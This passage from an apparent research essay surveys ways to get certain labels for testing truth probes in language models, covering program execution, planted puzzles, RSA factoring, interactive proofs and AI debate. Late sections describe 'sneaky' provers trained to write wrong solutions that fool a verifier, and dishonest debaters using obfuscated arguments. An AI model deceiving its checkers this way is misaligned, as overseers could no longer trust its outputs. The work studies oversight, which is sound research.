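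Gangloff's experiment tested the truth of mathematical statements, using 2,604 sentences of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c". The labels follow from the definitions and didn't come from a proof assistant. For each kind of structure, such as abelian groups, Gangloff trained a linear probe on sentences about all the other kinds, then tested whether it could separate true sentences from nearly true ones about the held-out kind. The probe reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 32-billion-parameter one. A linear probe trained on word counts scored only 0.20, so the vocabulary does not explain the result.

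This is good evidence that a truth probe can carry over from one mathematical concept to another. But it doesn't show whether the probe tracks truth or human opinion, because the answers are textbook facts, on which the two agree.

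## Labels from running programs

A proof assistant can label a statement only after somebody has found a proof. Questions about programs are often easier to label, because a computer can run the program and record what happens. A run firmly establishes what the program outputs for a given input, but it is weaker evidence that the program is correct, because correctness depends on what the program should do for every possible input.

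Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, use the example of a task that asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. This Python program does the job:

```
def A(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i in range(0, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += numbers[i]
    return total
```

Python counts positions from 0, and the loop visits every second position. For the list [7, 2, 4, 9, 5], program A reads 7, 4 and 5, skips the 4 because it is even, and outputs 7 + 5 = 12. Program B is identical except that its loop starts at 1, so it reads 2 and 9 and outputs 9. A language model made this mistake in the original example.

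"A outputs 12 for this list" is true whatever the program is for, but "B is incorrect" is true only if the first position counts as position 0. Counting from 1 makes B correct and A incorrect. A test can also fail to distinguish the programs, since both output 3 for the list [3, 3].

### What a program outputs

To label a statement about a program's output, the researcher runs the program and compares its output with the statement. Anyone can check the label by running the program again in the same environment. Python 2 evaluates 7/2 as 3, for example, while Python 3 gives 3.5. A direct translation of program A into C++ would ignore −3, because −3 % 2 is 1 in Python and −1 in C++. The language and library versions therefore belong in the file with the label.

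The next step is to remove randomness. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) contains 800 short Python functions with known outputs. It excludes functions that import libraries, read outside input, or depend on random numbers or on the order of items in a set. *ExecVerify* (2026) required programs that use libraries, so it searched their code for signs of randomness or file access and dropped the programs that had them.

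A text search can miss programs whose output varies, so it is safer to run each program several times as well. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) had accepted 320 contest programs before a final audit found two whose outputs varied. Each repeat should start Python afresh, because Python can change the order of text items in a set every time it starts, while repeats within one session would all use the same order.

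Some programs run for a very long time or never stop. Gu and colleagues dropped any that took more than two seconds. Reaching the limit doesn't prove that a program runs forever, and no general method can decide that for every program. But "This program stops within a million steps" can always be checked by running the program. Counting steps is better than counting seconds, because a label based on seconds can change on a faster computer.

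Models can predict many outputs without running the code. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.0% right on shorter runs and 77.0% on longer ones when it reasoned at length. With minimal reasoning, it got 46.2% and 32.9%. The minimal-reasoning scores matter more for a probe that reads the activations before any reasoning. Longer runs are more useful for ruling out a human simulator. Gu and colleagues chose functions that a good programmer could work out in about a minute, whereas one program in the newer benchmark runs its loop 1,002 times.

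A model's activations can contain a right answer that the model doesn't give. For *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 24,300 short programs with single-digit outputs and ran each one to confirm its answer. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the digit. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probes could read the right digit an average of 10.7 layers before the model's remaining layers could use it. When the programs had four arithmetic steps instead of two, the share of answers that reached a usable form and stayed right to the end fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, but the layer where a probe could first read the right digit hardly changed.

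A probe tried on 28 layers will sometimes give the right digit by chance, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required it to be correct at two or three layers in a row. Their probe reads which digit the program outputs, not whether a statement is true. To test a truth feature, a researcher would show the model statements such as "This program outputs 7" and check whether the feature is more active when they are true.

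### Whether a program is correct

A specification describes what a program should do for every allowed input, and tests check a sample of those inputs. A failed test proves that the program is incorrect, as long as the test's expected answer is right. Passing every test is weaker evidence that the program is correct, because it may still fail on an untested input. HumanEval and BigCodeBench, the two benchmarks that Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used, average only 7.8 and 5.6 tests per task, respectively.

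Sometimes a computer can test a program on every allowed input. If the specification allows only lists of up to four digits, there are 11,111 inputs, including the empty list, and a computer can run program A on all of them almost instantly. Comparing the outputs with those of a trusted reference program then settles whether A is correct. If the number of allowed inputs is unlimited, a proof in Lean that A meets its specification would also settle this.

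A researcher who wants matched pairs of correct and faulty programs can make them as follows:

1. Take a program that passes all the tests, and fix the environment and time limit.
2. Make one small change, such as starting the loop in program A at 1.
3. Run the tests again and label the changed program "incorrect" only if it fails.
4. Discard failures that are obvious from the text, such as syntax errors, and programs that merely ran out of time.
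5. Keep all versions of a task together, either in the data used to fit the probe or in the data used to test it.

The third step is necessary because some changes have no effect. Replacing "== 1" with "!= 0" in program A leaves it correct for every list of whole numbers. But passing the tests doesn't prove that a changed program is correct, since program B would pass if the only test were [3, 3].

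Faults made this way may not resemble the mistakes that people and models make. *SemGuard* (2025) instead pairs an incorrect solution with a nearly identical correct one, so the two usually differ in one local fault. This gives somewhat less control over the fault but makes the mistakes more realistic.

### Surface features that can pass for correctness

Correct programs often differ from faulty ones in ways unrelated to the fault. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how such differences affect language models that judge code in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They added the comment "correct code" to Python programs and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether each program was correct. Its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 82.8% on correct programs but fell from 80.7% to 65.3% on incorrect ones. Renaming the variables with random letters also made Claude accept more programs of both kinds. Adding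 an unused function made Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to accept Python programs and GPT-4o less likely.

These are verdicts from old models, not results from probes, but a probe fitted to the models' activations could easily pick up the same cues. Some cues are easy to remove. In *Where's the Bug?*, Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) deleted comments and renamed variables and functions that gave away the fault in two of their datasets. Length is harder to remove. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), which concerns code that a model has yet to write, subtracted whatever prompt length could explain, and the probe lost only a little performance.

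The effect of familiar idioms is harder to subtract. In the example from Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, the correct program is a compact one-line sum and the faulty one is a loop. Both attempt the same task, so pairing by task controls for the subject but not the style, and a probe could learn to treat compact code as correct. Programs A and B have the same length, names and idioms, which removes those cues.

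One cue remains if A is always the correct program, because the probe can look for the edited digit. Using each program in both true and false statements removes it:

| Statement | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| It outputs 12 for [7, 2, 4, 9, 5] | true | false |
| It outputs 9 for [7, 2, 4, 9, 5] | false | true |
| It always gives the sum of the odd numbers at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on | true | false |
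| It always gives the sum of the odd numbers at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on | false | true |

As with the factoring statements, neither the code nor the claim alone reveals the label. The last two rows achieve this by changing the specification instead of the program. Most datasets lack a second specification. For example, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) has a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks, but only one set of requirements per task.

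### Reading correctness from activations

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues looked for a correctness feature in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model a task with a correct program, then the same task with a faulty one, and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and took the direction along which these differences varied most. They used labels to decide which end of the direction meant "correct" and which layer to use. Finding the direction took only 15 tasks from HumanEval or 46 from BigCodeBench, and choosing the layer took the same number again.

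For each remaining task, the probe had to pick the one correct program out of four. The researchers compared it with two alternatives: choosing the program the model was most likely to write, and asking the model how confident it was in each. The ranges cover the four models:

| Method | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing one of four | 25% | 25% |
| Likelihood of the code | 5–6% | 21–37% |
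| Stated confidence, better of two versions | 25–41% | 7–41% |
| Probe fitted on the same benchmark | 50–56% | 41–61% |

The probe beat both alternatives for every model. But the 5–6% for likelihood is suspicious because it is far worse than guessing. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while other language models had written the three faulty ones. The tested models probably assigned higher likelihood to code written by other models, in which case a program's source indicates whether it is correct, and a probe could use that cue too.

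Some other results fit this explanation. The researchers also fitted probes on tasks for which one language model had written both the correct and the faulty program. These probes scored between 12% and 33% on BigCodeBench. But they were fitted on only five pairs, which may be enough to explain the low scores, and one of them reached 63% on HumanEval. When the probed model had written all the candidates itself, few of the differences between methods were statistically significant.

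A follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), tested 576 combinations of model, data and method. Using the simple difference between average activations generally worked better than the original method. The best option for other choices depended on the benchmark, so a single score reflects the method as much as the model. On BigCodeBench, one probe based on the simple difference scored 71–77% when it averaged the activations over the program and 48–54% when it used only the last position. On HumanEval, the last position worked better, scoring 65–75% against 50–64% for averaging.

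The researchers also tested whether cleaner pairs give a better probe. They introduced one fault at a time into the reference solutions, using twenty kinds of edit, such as replacing + with − or deleting a statement. They kept only the edited programs that failed the tests, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. As a further control, they had a language model rewrite the faulty programs without changing their behaviour, and kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original.

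| Faulty programs used to fit the probe | BigCodeBench, new edited programs | BigCodeBench, original candidates | HumanEval, new edited programs | HumanEval, original candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts by language models | not tested | 56.7% | not tested | 52.8% |
| Reference solutions with one fault | 83.3% | 19.6% | 71.6% | 47.6% |
| The same, plus rewrites | 81.7% | 19.0% | 71.1% | 48.5% |

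The probes recognised new seeded faults well, and rewriting the programs made little difference. On HumanEval they were also nearly as good at choosing among the original candidates, but on BigCodeBench they did worse than guessing. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench itself raised the score from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different skill from judging an independent attempt. They may be right, but the original candidates are a doubtful basis for comparison. The probe that scored 56.7% was trained and tested on pairs in which the source of the program matched the label. Seeded faults remove that cue, so some of the drop could come from losing this shortcut.

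The seeded pairs have their own cue, because the faulty program is always the edited one. A probe could reach 83.3% by detecting that a line looks out of place. Making harmless edits to the correct programs, such as replacing "== 1" with "!= 0", would test this. The equivalent for the original candidates is to take the correct and faulty programs from the same writer.

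## Labels from puzzles built around a known solution

In planting, the researcher picks a solution at random and builds a puzzle around it, whereas proof searches and test suites start with a question and then look for its answer. A planted label therefore takes almost no work to produce, and the puzzle is new to every model. Planting also avoids the bias towards questions that a solver can handle.

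### How to plant a solution

A researcher can plant a factoring problem by picking two large primes at random, multiplying them and showing the model only the product. As with 8051, the two primes determine whether any statement about the product's divisors is true.

Some of these statements can be checked from the product without factoring it. For example, if both primes have five digits, "The smaller factor is below 30,000" must be true whenever the product is below 900 million, because two primes above 30,000 would have a larger product. The last-digit statements used for 8051 don't have this problem.

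Satisfiability takes a little more work. A formula is a list of clauses, and each clause here joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation, such as P or not P. The simplest recipe has four steps:

1. Set each variable to true or false at random. Call this assignment A.
2. Pick three variables at random and put "not" in front of each with probability one half.
3. Keep the clause if A makes at least one of its literals true, and throw it away otherwise.
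4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough clauses.

Suppose the assignment A makes P and Q true and R and S false. The clause "P or not Q or S" stays because P is true, but "not P or not Q or R" is removed because all three literals are false. The finished formula must be satisfiable, and A is the certificate.

### How the formula can reveal its solution

Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) explain in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that this recipe tends to produce easy puzzles. Three variables allow eight patterns of "not", which together contain 24 literals, and A makes 12 of them true. Step 3 removes the one pattern whose three literals are all false, which leaves 12 true literals out of 21. Each literal in the formula therefore agrees with A with probability 12/21, or 4/7.

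That is only slightly better than a coin flip, but each variable appears many times. The hardest random formulas have about 4.27 clauses per variable. With three literals per clause, each variable appears about 13 times. Someone who wants to know whether A makes P true can count how often P appears with and without "not" and go with the majority. This works if at least 7 of the 13 appearances agree with A:

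P(correct) = Σ C(13, j) (4/7)^j (3/7)^(13−j), summed over j = 7 to 13, which is about 0.70

The majority vote therefore recovers about 70% of the variables without any reasoning about the clauses. With eight clauses per variable, it recovers about 76%. A search program that starts from this guess has much less searching left to do.

The same bias can reveal whether a formula is satisfiable if the "yes" formulas are planted and the "no" formulas are purely random. For a variable that appears 13 times, the squared difference between the number of appearances with "not" and the number without averages 13 in a random formula and about 16 in a planted one. On formulas with 200 variables, a classifier that only averages these squares would reach an AUROC above 0.9. A probe could rely on the same signal and seem to track truth.

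### Quieter ways to plant

A planting is quiet if the hidden solution leaves few traces. *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) describes the aim as planting a solution that shares many important properties with one drawn at random from all the puzzle's solutions.

One fix, from Achlioptas, Jia and Moore's *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, is to keep only clauses that both A and its exact opposite satisfy. This also removes the pattern in which A makes all three literals true, so the two biases cancel. But Jia and colleagues report that WalkSAT, a program that repeatedly changes one variable at a time, still solves these formulas fairly quickly. The method also rules out questions about single variables, because every variable is true in one hidden solution and false in the other.

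Jia and colleagues instead hide one assignment, A, and choose clauses that A satisfies, with probability proportional to q^t, where t is the number of literals in the clause that are true under A. Setting q below 1 favours clauses with few true literals. At q = 0.618, literals agree with A half the time.

| Share of clauses | Simple recipe | A and its opposite | Weighted, q = 0.618 |
|---|---|---|---|
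| A makes one literal true | 42.9% | 50% | 57.3% |
| A makes two literals true | 42.9% | 50% | 35.4% |
| A makes three literals true | 14.3% | 0% | 7.3% |
| Literals that agree with A | 57.1% | 50% | 50% |

In their tests at 5.5 clauses per variable, WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially with the size of the weighted formulas, but only polynomially for the other two kinds. Lowering q further made the formulas even harder, because most literals then disagreed with A. These formulas are useful for testing solvers, but they are bad for testing probes because a probe can learn to predict A by choosing the less common sign of each variable. At q = 0.5, for example, only 47% of literals agree with A.

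Even at q = 0.618, pairs of literals are still biased, because if A makes one literal in a clause true, the other two are more likely than usual to be false. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, measure this with r, the smallest number of literals that must be examined together to detect any bias. The simple recipe has r = 1 and the weighted one has r = 2. With n variables, the best general methods they describe need roughly n^(r/2) clauses to find the hidden assignment. For r = 2 that is roughly n clauses, which a hard formula already has.

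Keeping only clauses with one or three true literals, in a ratio of three to one, raises r to 3. But every clause then has an odd number of true literals, so it can be written as a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly. Feldman and colleagues note that mixing in a small share of random clauses blocks this attack. However, one in eight of those random clauses would contradict A, so the formula might no longer be satisfiable and we could no longer be sure the label is correct.

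Longer clauses allow a higher r. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) extends this approach to several hidden solutions at chosen distances apart. The hardness results in both papers cover statistical algorithms, which only estimate averages over clauses. Counting "not"s is one such method, so the results are relevant to cues a probe might pick up. But the results describe how difficulty grows with formula size, and they guarantee little about a formula short enough to fit in a prompt.

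Other puzzles are easier to build around a known solution without making them noticeably different from random ones. For example, a graph colouring puzzle can be built by giving each point one of three colours and then drawing lines only between points of different colours. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) found that, for a class of problems that includes this one, puzzles built around a known solution match ordinary random ones in many properties.

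However the puzzles are generated, a simple classifier trained on the text can be used to check for label leaks, as with the factoring statements. For these puzzles, the classifier should use counts of literals and pairs.

### Making the "no" instances

A planted assignment shows that a formula is satisfiable, so it can certify only a "yes", whereas a factorisation can also certify a "no". The unsatisfiable formulas have to come from another source.

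Random formulas with well over 4.27 clauses per variable are almost certainly unsatisfiable, but a solver still has to find a proof for each one to make the label certain. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, get their yes-no labels by running solvers. They aim for equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems and discard any on which the solver runs out of time. The resulting labels are reliable, but the dataset is again biased towards problems that a solver can finish.

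A researcher can also plant a contradiction. The researcher starts with the clauses "P" and "not P", which cannot both be true, then replaces each clause C with two longer ones, "C or Q" and "C or not Q". Together these still require C, so the contradiction remains. A second round gives eight clauses with three literals each, which the researcher can mix into a larger random formula. Reversing the steps gives a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. However, pairs of clauses that differ by a single "not" are rare in random formulas, so a probe could detect these pairs instead of the contradiction. Adding similar pairs to the satisfiable formulas would help.

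Researchers can get both true and false statements from one type of formula by asking about a variable P. The statement "P is true in every solution" is false if the researcher has planted two solutions that give P different values. To certify the statement as true, the researcher adds the clause "not P" and has a solver prove that no solution remains. This proof is needed even if P is true in the planted solution A, because the formula may have unplanted solutions in which P is false.

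### Current puzzle generators

Several groups have built puzzle generators to train and test language models. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100, on subjects including algebra, logic, graphs and games, each with a program that checks answers. Users set the difficulty by changing quantities such as the number of points in a graph or the length of a word. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 71.9% lower on code and 33.8% lower on graphs with the hard settings than with the easy ones. Its overall score on the hard settings was 63.5%, the highest of the models tested.

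In *SATURN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generate satisfiable formulas and ask a model to find an assignment that satisfies each one. Their generator allows every clause pattern that the hidden assignment satisfies, so its three-literal formulas should have the 4/7 bias. Users set the number of variables, clauses and literals per clause. The table compares random guessing with a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training on these puzzles. The guessing rates come from counting the assignments that would satisfy a formula made this way.

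| Three-literal formulas | Random guess | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 variables, 13 clauses | about 17% | 53.9% | 89.5% |
| 5 variables, 25 clauses | about 5% | 12.3% | 44.7% |
| 7 variables, 40 clauses | about 1% | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Liu and colleagues estimate a puzzle's difficulty as log₂ k + 2 log₂ l − n + k/n, where n is the number of literals per clause, k the number of variables and l the number of clauses. This gives 8.4 for the puzzles in the first row and 8.6 for puzzles with six literals, seven variables and 40 clauses. But the untrained model solved 53.9% of the first set and 24.4% of the second, so the formula is only a rough guide and difficulty still has to be measured. Even the hardest puzzles in the table would be poor at ruling out a human simulator, because seven variables have only 128 possible assignments and a patient person could try them all.

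*NP-ENGINE* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses larger puzzles, covering ten optimisation problems at three levels of difficulty set mainly by size. In one, the task is to find a short round trip through 45 to 55 cities. The reference answers come from approximate methods instead of planting. A trip of 900 kilometres proves that "There is a round trip of at most 900 kilometres" is true, but it doesn't prove that "There is one of at most 890" is false. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid answer to 91.5% of the benchmark's problems. Its answers averaged 76.9% of the reference quality, counting invalid ones as zero.

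Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, control the difficulty of each puzzle type with a single number, which sets properties such as the depth of a proof or the length of a plan. On most tasks, GPT-5 failed more often at the higher difficulty setting. Their generator also limits how often each answer appears in a batch, which helps keep true and false labels balanced. They warn that a small fraction of the puzzles may contain errors despite checks by outside solvers.

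A puzzle's difficulty setting may mean little for newer models. Sun and Meel tested several on Enigmata, an existing collection of puzzles:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.2% | 68.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.0% | 33.2% | 24.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well at every difficulty level, while the much smaller Qwen model got about half as many right on hard puzzles as on easy ones. Researchers therefore have to find the level that separates people from a model for each model. The Claude and GPT models also reasoned at high effort, so a probe at the end of the question, before this reasoning, might find less than these scores suggest.

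### Puzzles that are too hard for the model

Planting a solution makes it easy to create a puzzle that nobody else can solve. A researcher can multiply two 135-digit primes on a laptop in a fraction of a second and then have perfectly reliable labels for statements about the product. But if the model can't work out the factors either, those labels can't distinguish a truth feature from a human simulator.

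Some types of puzzle may have no size at which the model beats chance and people don't. Quiet planting can make this worse, because removing a shortcut for the probe may also remove the model's only way of solving the puzzle.

The RSA challenge numbers show how much a model's ability to find an answer can differ from what its activations contain. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, RSA Security published a list of products of two secret primes in 1991 and offered prizes for factoring them. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, records that Eric Lu factored RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. RSA-260 is named for its 260 decimal digits and is 862 bits long, according to *New RSA number factored*.

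Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, which is named for its length in bits. Weis (2026) gives both primes in *RSA-896* and says he did the factoring with Claude. The smaller prime ends in 9, so the statement "The smaller prime factor of RSA-896 ends in 9" is now labeled "true".

Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs). Claude did not factor the number itself; the software did, after running for ten days and using about 30 GPU-years of computing. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) likewise attributes the year's factoring records to faster engineering, not new mathematics.

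If Claude had been shown only RSA-896 before that run, its activations would almost certainly not have contained the factors, because one pass through a language model uses a tiny fraction of the computation the run used. A probe applied then could have done no better than chance. Once the program prints the factors, Claude can answer correctly, but so can anyone who reads the output.

Sun and Meel trained models to write programs that call a solver, which raised Qwen3.5-9B from 14.1% to 97.2% on a set of yes-no satisfiability puzzles. This shows that the model can translate a puzzle into code and use the result, but not that it has the answer before the solver runs. A researcher choosing puzzles for a probe should therefore measure accuracy with tools switched off.

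Now that Weis has published the factors, RSA-896 also has the same weakness as 8051, because a newer model may simply remember them.

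## Checking more questions with interactive proofs, spot checks and long computations

The factors of RSA-896 fit on a page, and one multiplication confirms them. Many other questions, such as whether a large formula is unsatisfiable, have no known certificate that short. A checker can still settle some of them if we allow a tiny chance of error, let it query a more powerful computer, or run it for a very long time.

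### Checking a matrix product with random vectors

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the school method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that checks a proposed product of that size in a few million steps. To check whether A × B = C:

1. Choose a list r of n numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
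2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if the two results differ.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the proposed C has 51 instead of 50. If r = (0, 1), then B × r = (6, 8) and A × (6, 8) = (22, 50), but C × r = (22, 51), so the test rejects C. If r = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the test misses the error.

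A wrong C passes at most half the time. If an entry of C is wrong and every number in r is fixed except the one that multiplies it, changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can't be zero both times. A wrong C has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 rounds with fresh random lists. A correct C always passes, so only the label "true" can be wrong. Whoever supplies C must not know the lists in advance.

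Spot checks without this algebra are much weaker. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries, so recomputing 20 random entries would find a single error only once in 50,000 attempts on average. Multiplying by r combines all the entries in a row, so a single error has a good chance of showing up.

### Interactive proofs and the sum-check protocol

An interactive proof replaces the written certificate with a conversation. A verifier, which has limited time but can make random choices, questions a prover, which may have unlimited computing power and may send false answers. The MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) require that an honest prover convince the verifier of a true statement with probability at least 2/3, and that no prover convince it of a false one with probability above 1/3. Repeating the conversation and taking the majority verdict makes both errors as rare as needed.

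The sum-check protocol proves the sum of a polynomial over all inputs of 0 and 1. It can therefore prove how many assignments satisfy a logical formula, once the formula is written as a polynomial. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not P" becomes 1 − x, "P and Q" becomes xy, and "P or Q" becomes f(x, y) = x + y − xy. This f is 0 when both variables are 0 and 1 otherwise, so adding it over the four assignments gives 3, the number that satisfy "P or Q". If the polynomial for a whole formula adds up to 0, the formula is unsatisfiable.

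All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime, which must be larger than any possible sum. With 101 as the prime, the protocol for f is:

1. The prover states the sum and sends a polynomial g(x), which should equal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1).
2. The verifier checks that g has the right form and that g(0) + g(1) equals the stated sum. It then sends a random number s.
3. The prover sends h(y), which should equal f(s, y).
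4. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = g(s). It then picks a random number t and calculates f(s, t) itself to check that h(t) matches.

The table shows an honest prover and one that states a sum of 4, with s = 5 and t = 3. The remainder of −7 is 94.

| | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Stated sum | 3 | 4 |
| g(x) | 1 + x | 1 + 2x |
| g(0) + g(1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| g(5) | 6 | 11 |
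| h(y) | 5 − 4y | 5 + y |
| h(0) + h(1) | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| h(3) | −7 | 8 |
| f(5, 3), calculated by the verifier | −7 | −7 |
| Verdict | accept | reject |

A prover that states a wrong sum must send a wrong g to pass the first check. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the wrong g gives the right value for at most one of the 101 choices of s. In the table, that choice is 0. For any other s, the prover has to send a wrong h, which matches the true h for at most one choice of t. The prover's chance of passing every check with a wrong sum is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%.

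In general, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most md/p, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any variable, and p is the prime. For a formula with 100 variables that each appear at most 30 times, a prime near 2¹²⁸ makes this chance less than 10⁻³⁵. The verifier needs only 100 short rounds, even though there are about 10³⁰ assignments.

Adi Shamir used this protocol to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-no questions that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of yes-no questions that a computer can answer using memory polynomial in the question's length, with no limit on time. It includes whether a formula is unsatisfiable and whether a player can force a win in a board game of limited length. So a verifier can check answers to questions that seem far beyond NP.

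In the sum-check protocol, the straightforward prover adds up a value for each of the 10³⁰ assignments, which no computer can do. According to MIT, Shamir's prover can also take exponentially longer than the original computation. Doubly efficient interactive proofs avoid this problem for some computations. The prover's time stays below a fixed power of the size of the computation, and the verifier's time depends mainly on the length of the input and the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. These proofs suit computations with many steps that can run in parallel.

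*Sable* (2026) uses sum-check to prove that a language model with particular weights produced a particular text. Its verifier replays a recorded exchange, so other people can rerun the check. Ordinary sum-check needs exact arithmetic, but models usually round their numbers. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, extends it to sums that are only approximately right. These proofs can label statements about what a model wrote, but not statements about whether the text is true.

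### Reading a small part of a long proof

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a written certificate that the checker can test by reading only a few bits. In an ordinary proof with a million lines, one bad line can ruin the conclusion, and a checker that samples a few lines will probably miss it. The PCP theorem shows that a computer can rewrite any certificate for an NP question so that a false claim produces errors throughout the text. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that three randomly chosen bits are then enough for a meaningful check. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, repeating such a check σ times can cut the error to 2^−σ. Twenty repetitions therefore give the same bound as 20 rounds of Freivalds' test. A PCP saves the checker reading time, but somebody still has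 to find the original certificate.

Debate uses a second prover to find errors in the first prover's work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple protocol for a circuit, which is a calculation broken into small logical steps called gates. One prover writes down the output of every gate. The other either accepts the calculation or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier then checks that one gate by reading its number, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the verifier reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The verdict is right as long as the prover defending the correct answer is honest and able to do the calculation.

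Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Their version covers the same class of questions as Shamir's theorem, but debate also works when some steps depend on a "black box", such as a person's judgement, that the verifier can query but not analyse.

| Method | What it can settle | Time the honest prover needs | Can steps use human judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | Any PSPACE question | Unlimited | No |
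| Doubly efficient interactive proof | Circuits, most cheaply those with short chains of steps | A fixed power of the circuit's size | No |
| Debate | Any PSPACE question | Unlimited | Yes |
| Doubly efficient debate | A computation of T steps | About T log T steps | Yes |

The last row is the main result of the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest prover has unlimited time. The verifier's time grows only with log T, and the number of human judgements it needs doesn't grow with T. This version requires cross-examination, in which the verifier questions separate copies of a prover, and the copies can't see each other's answers.

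A fixed number of judgements can still be large. When people's answers vary at random, the number grows with K², where K measures how much a small change in those answers can affect the final result. The constants in the published protocol give about 20 million judgements even when K = 1, although constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary.

The protocol also assumes that the honest prover can write out its reasoning in a form that people could check in full, given enough time. If it can't, debate can fail because of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest prover can quickly write an argument with a flaw that the honest prover would need exponential time to find.

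### Training models as provers and verifiers

In the theorems, the verifier follows fixed rules exactly. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced games that train both the prover and the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) that the original game, in which the prover sends a single message, corresponds to NP. Allowing more rounds extends the theory to PSPACE, but their verifier still has to learn from labelled examples.

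Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, learned to write "helpful" solutions, which were correct and convinced the verifier, and, when told to be "sneaky", wrong solutions that fooled it. Training worked when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but was unstable at a ten-thousandth. With equal power, the verifier didn't become harder to fool. People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on.

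The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, about 60% compared with 80%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by training one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, 57.0% of the solver's solutions and 56.9% of the rewritten ones were correct, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with the ordinary game. Part of that gap may exist because the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

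The rewritten solutions kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, including when it was wrong. A verifier would have to reject the 43% that are wrong before anyone could use its verdicts as labels, and training a verifier doesn't guarantee that it will. *Trust but Verify* (2026) instead uses the exchange between prover and verifier to decide whether a model should answer or abstain. This may raise accuracy on the questions the model answers, but it doesn't certify any of those answers.

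Self-proving models are more promising for labels. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, they use a fixed, hand-written verifier whose protection against false claims holds for every prover. Training affects only how often the model proves a correct answer. Questions where it fails must stay unlabelled, so the labelled set will again lean towards questions that are easy for the model.

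### Paying for a long computation

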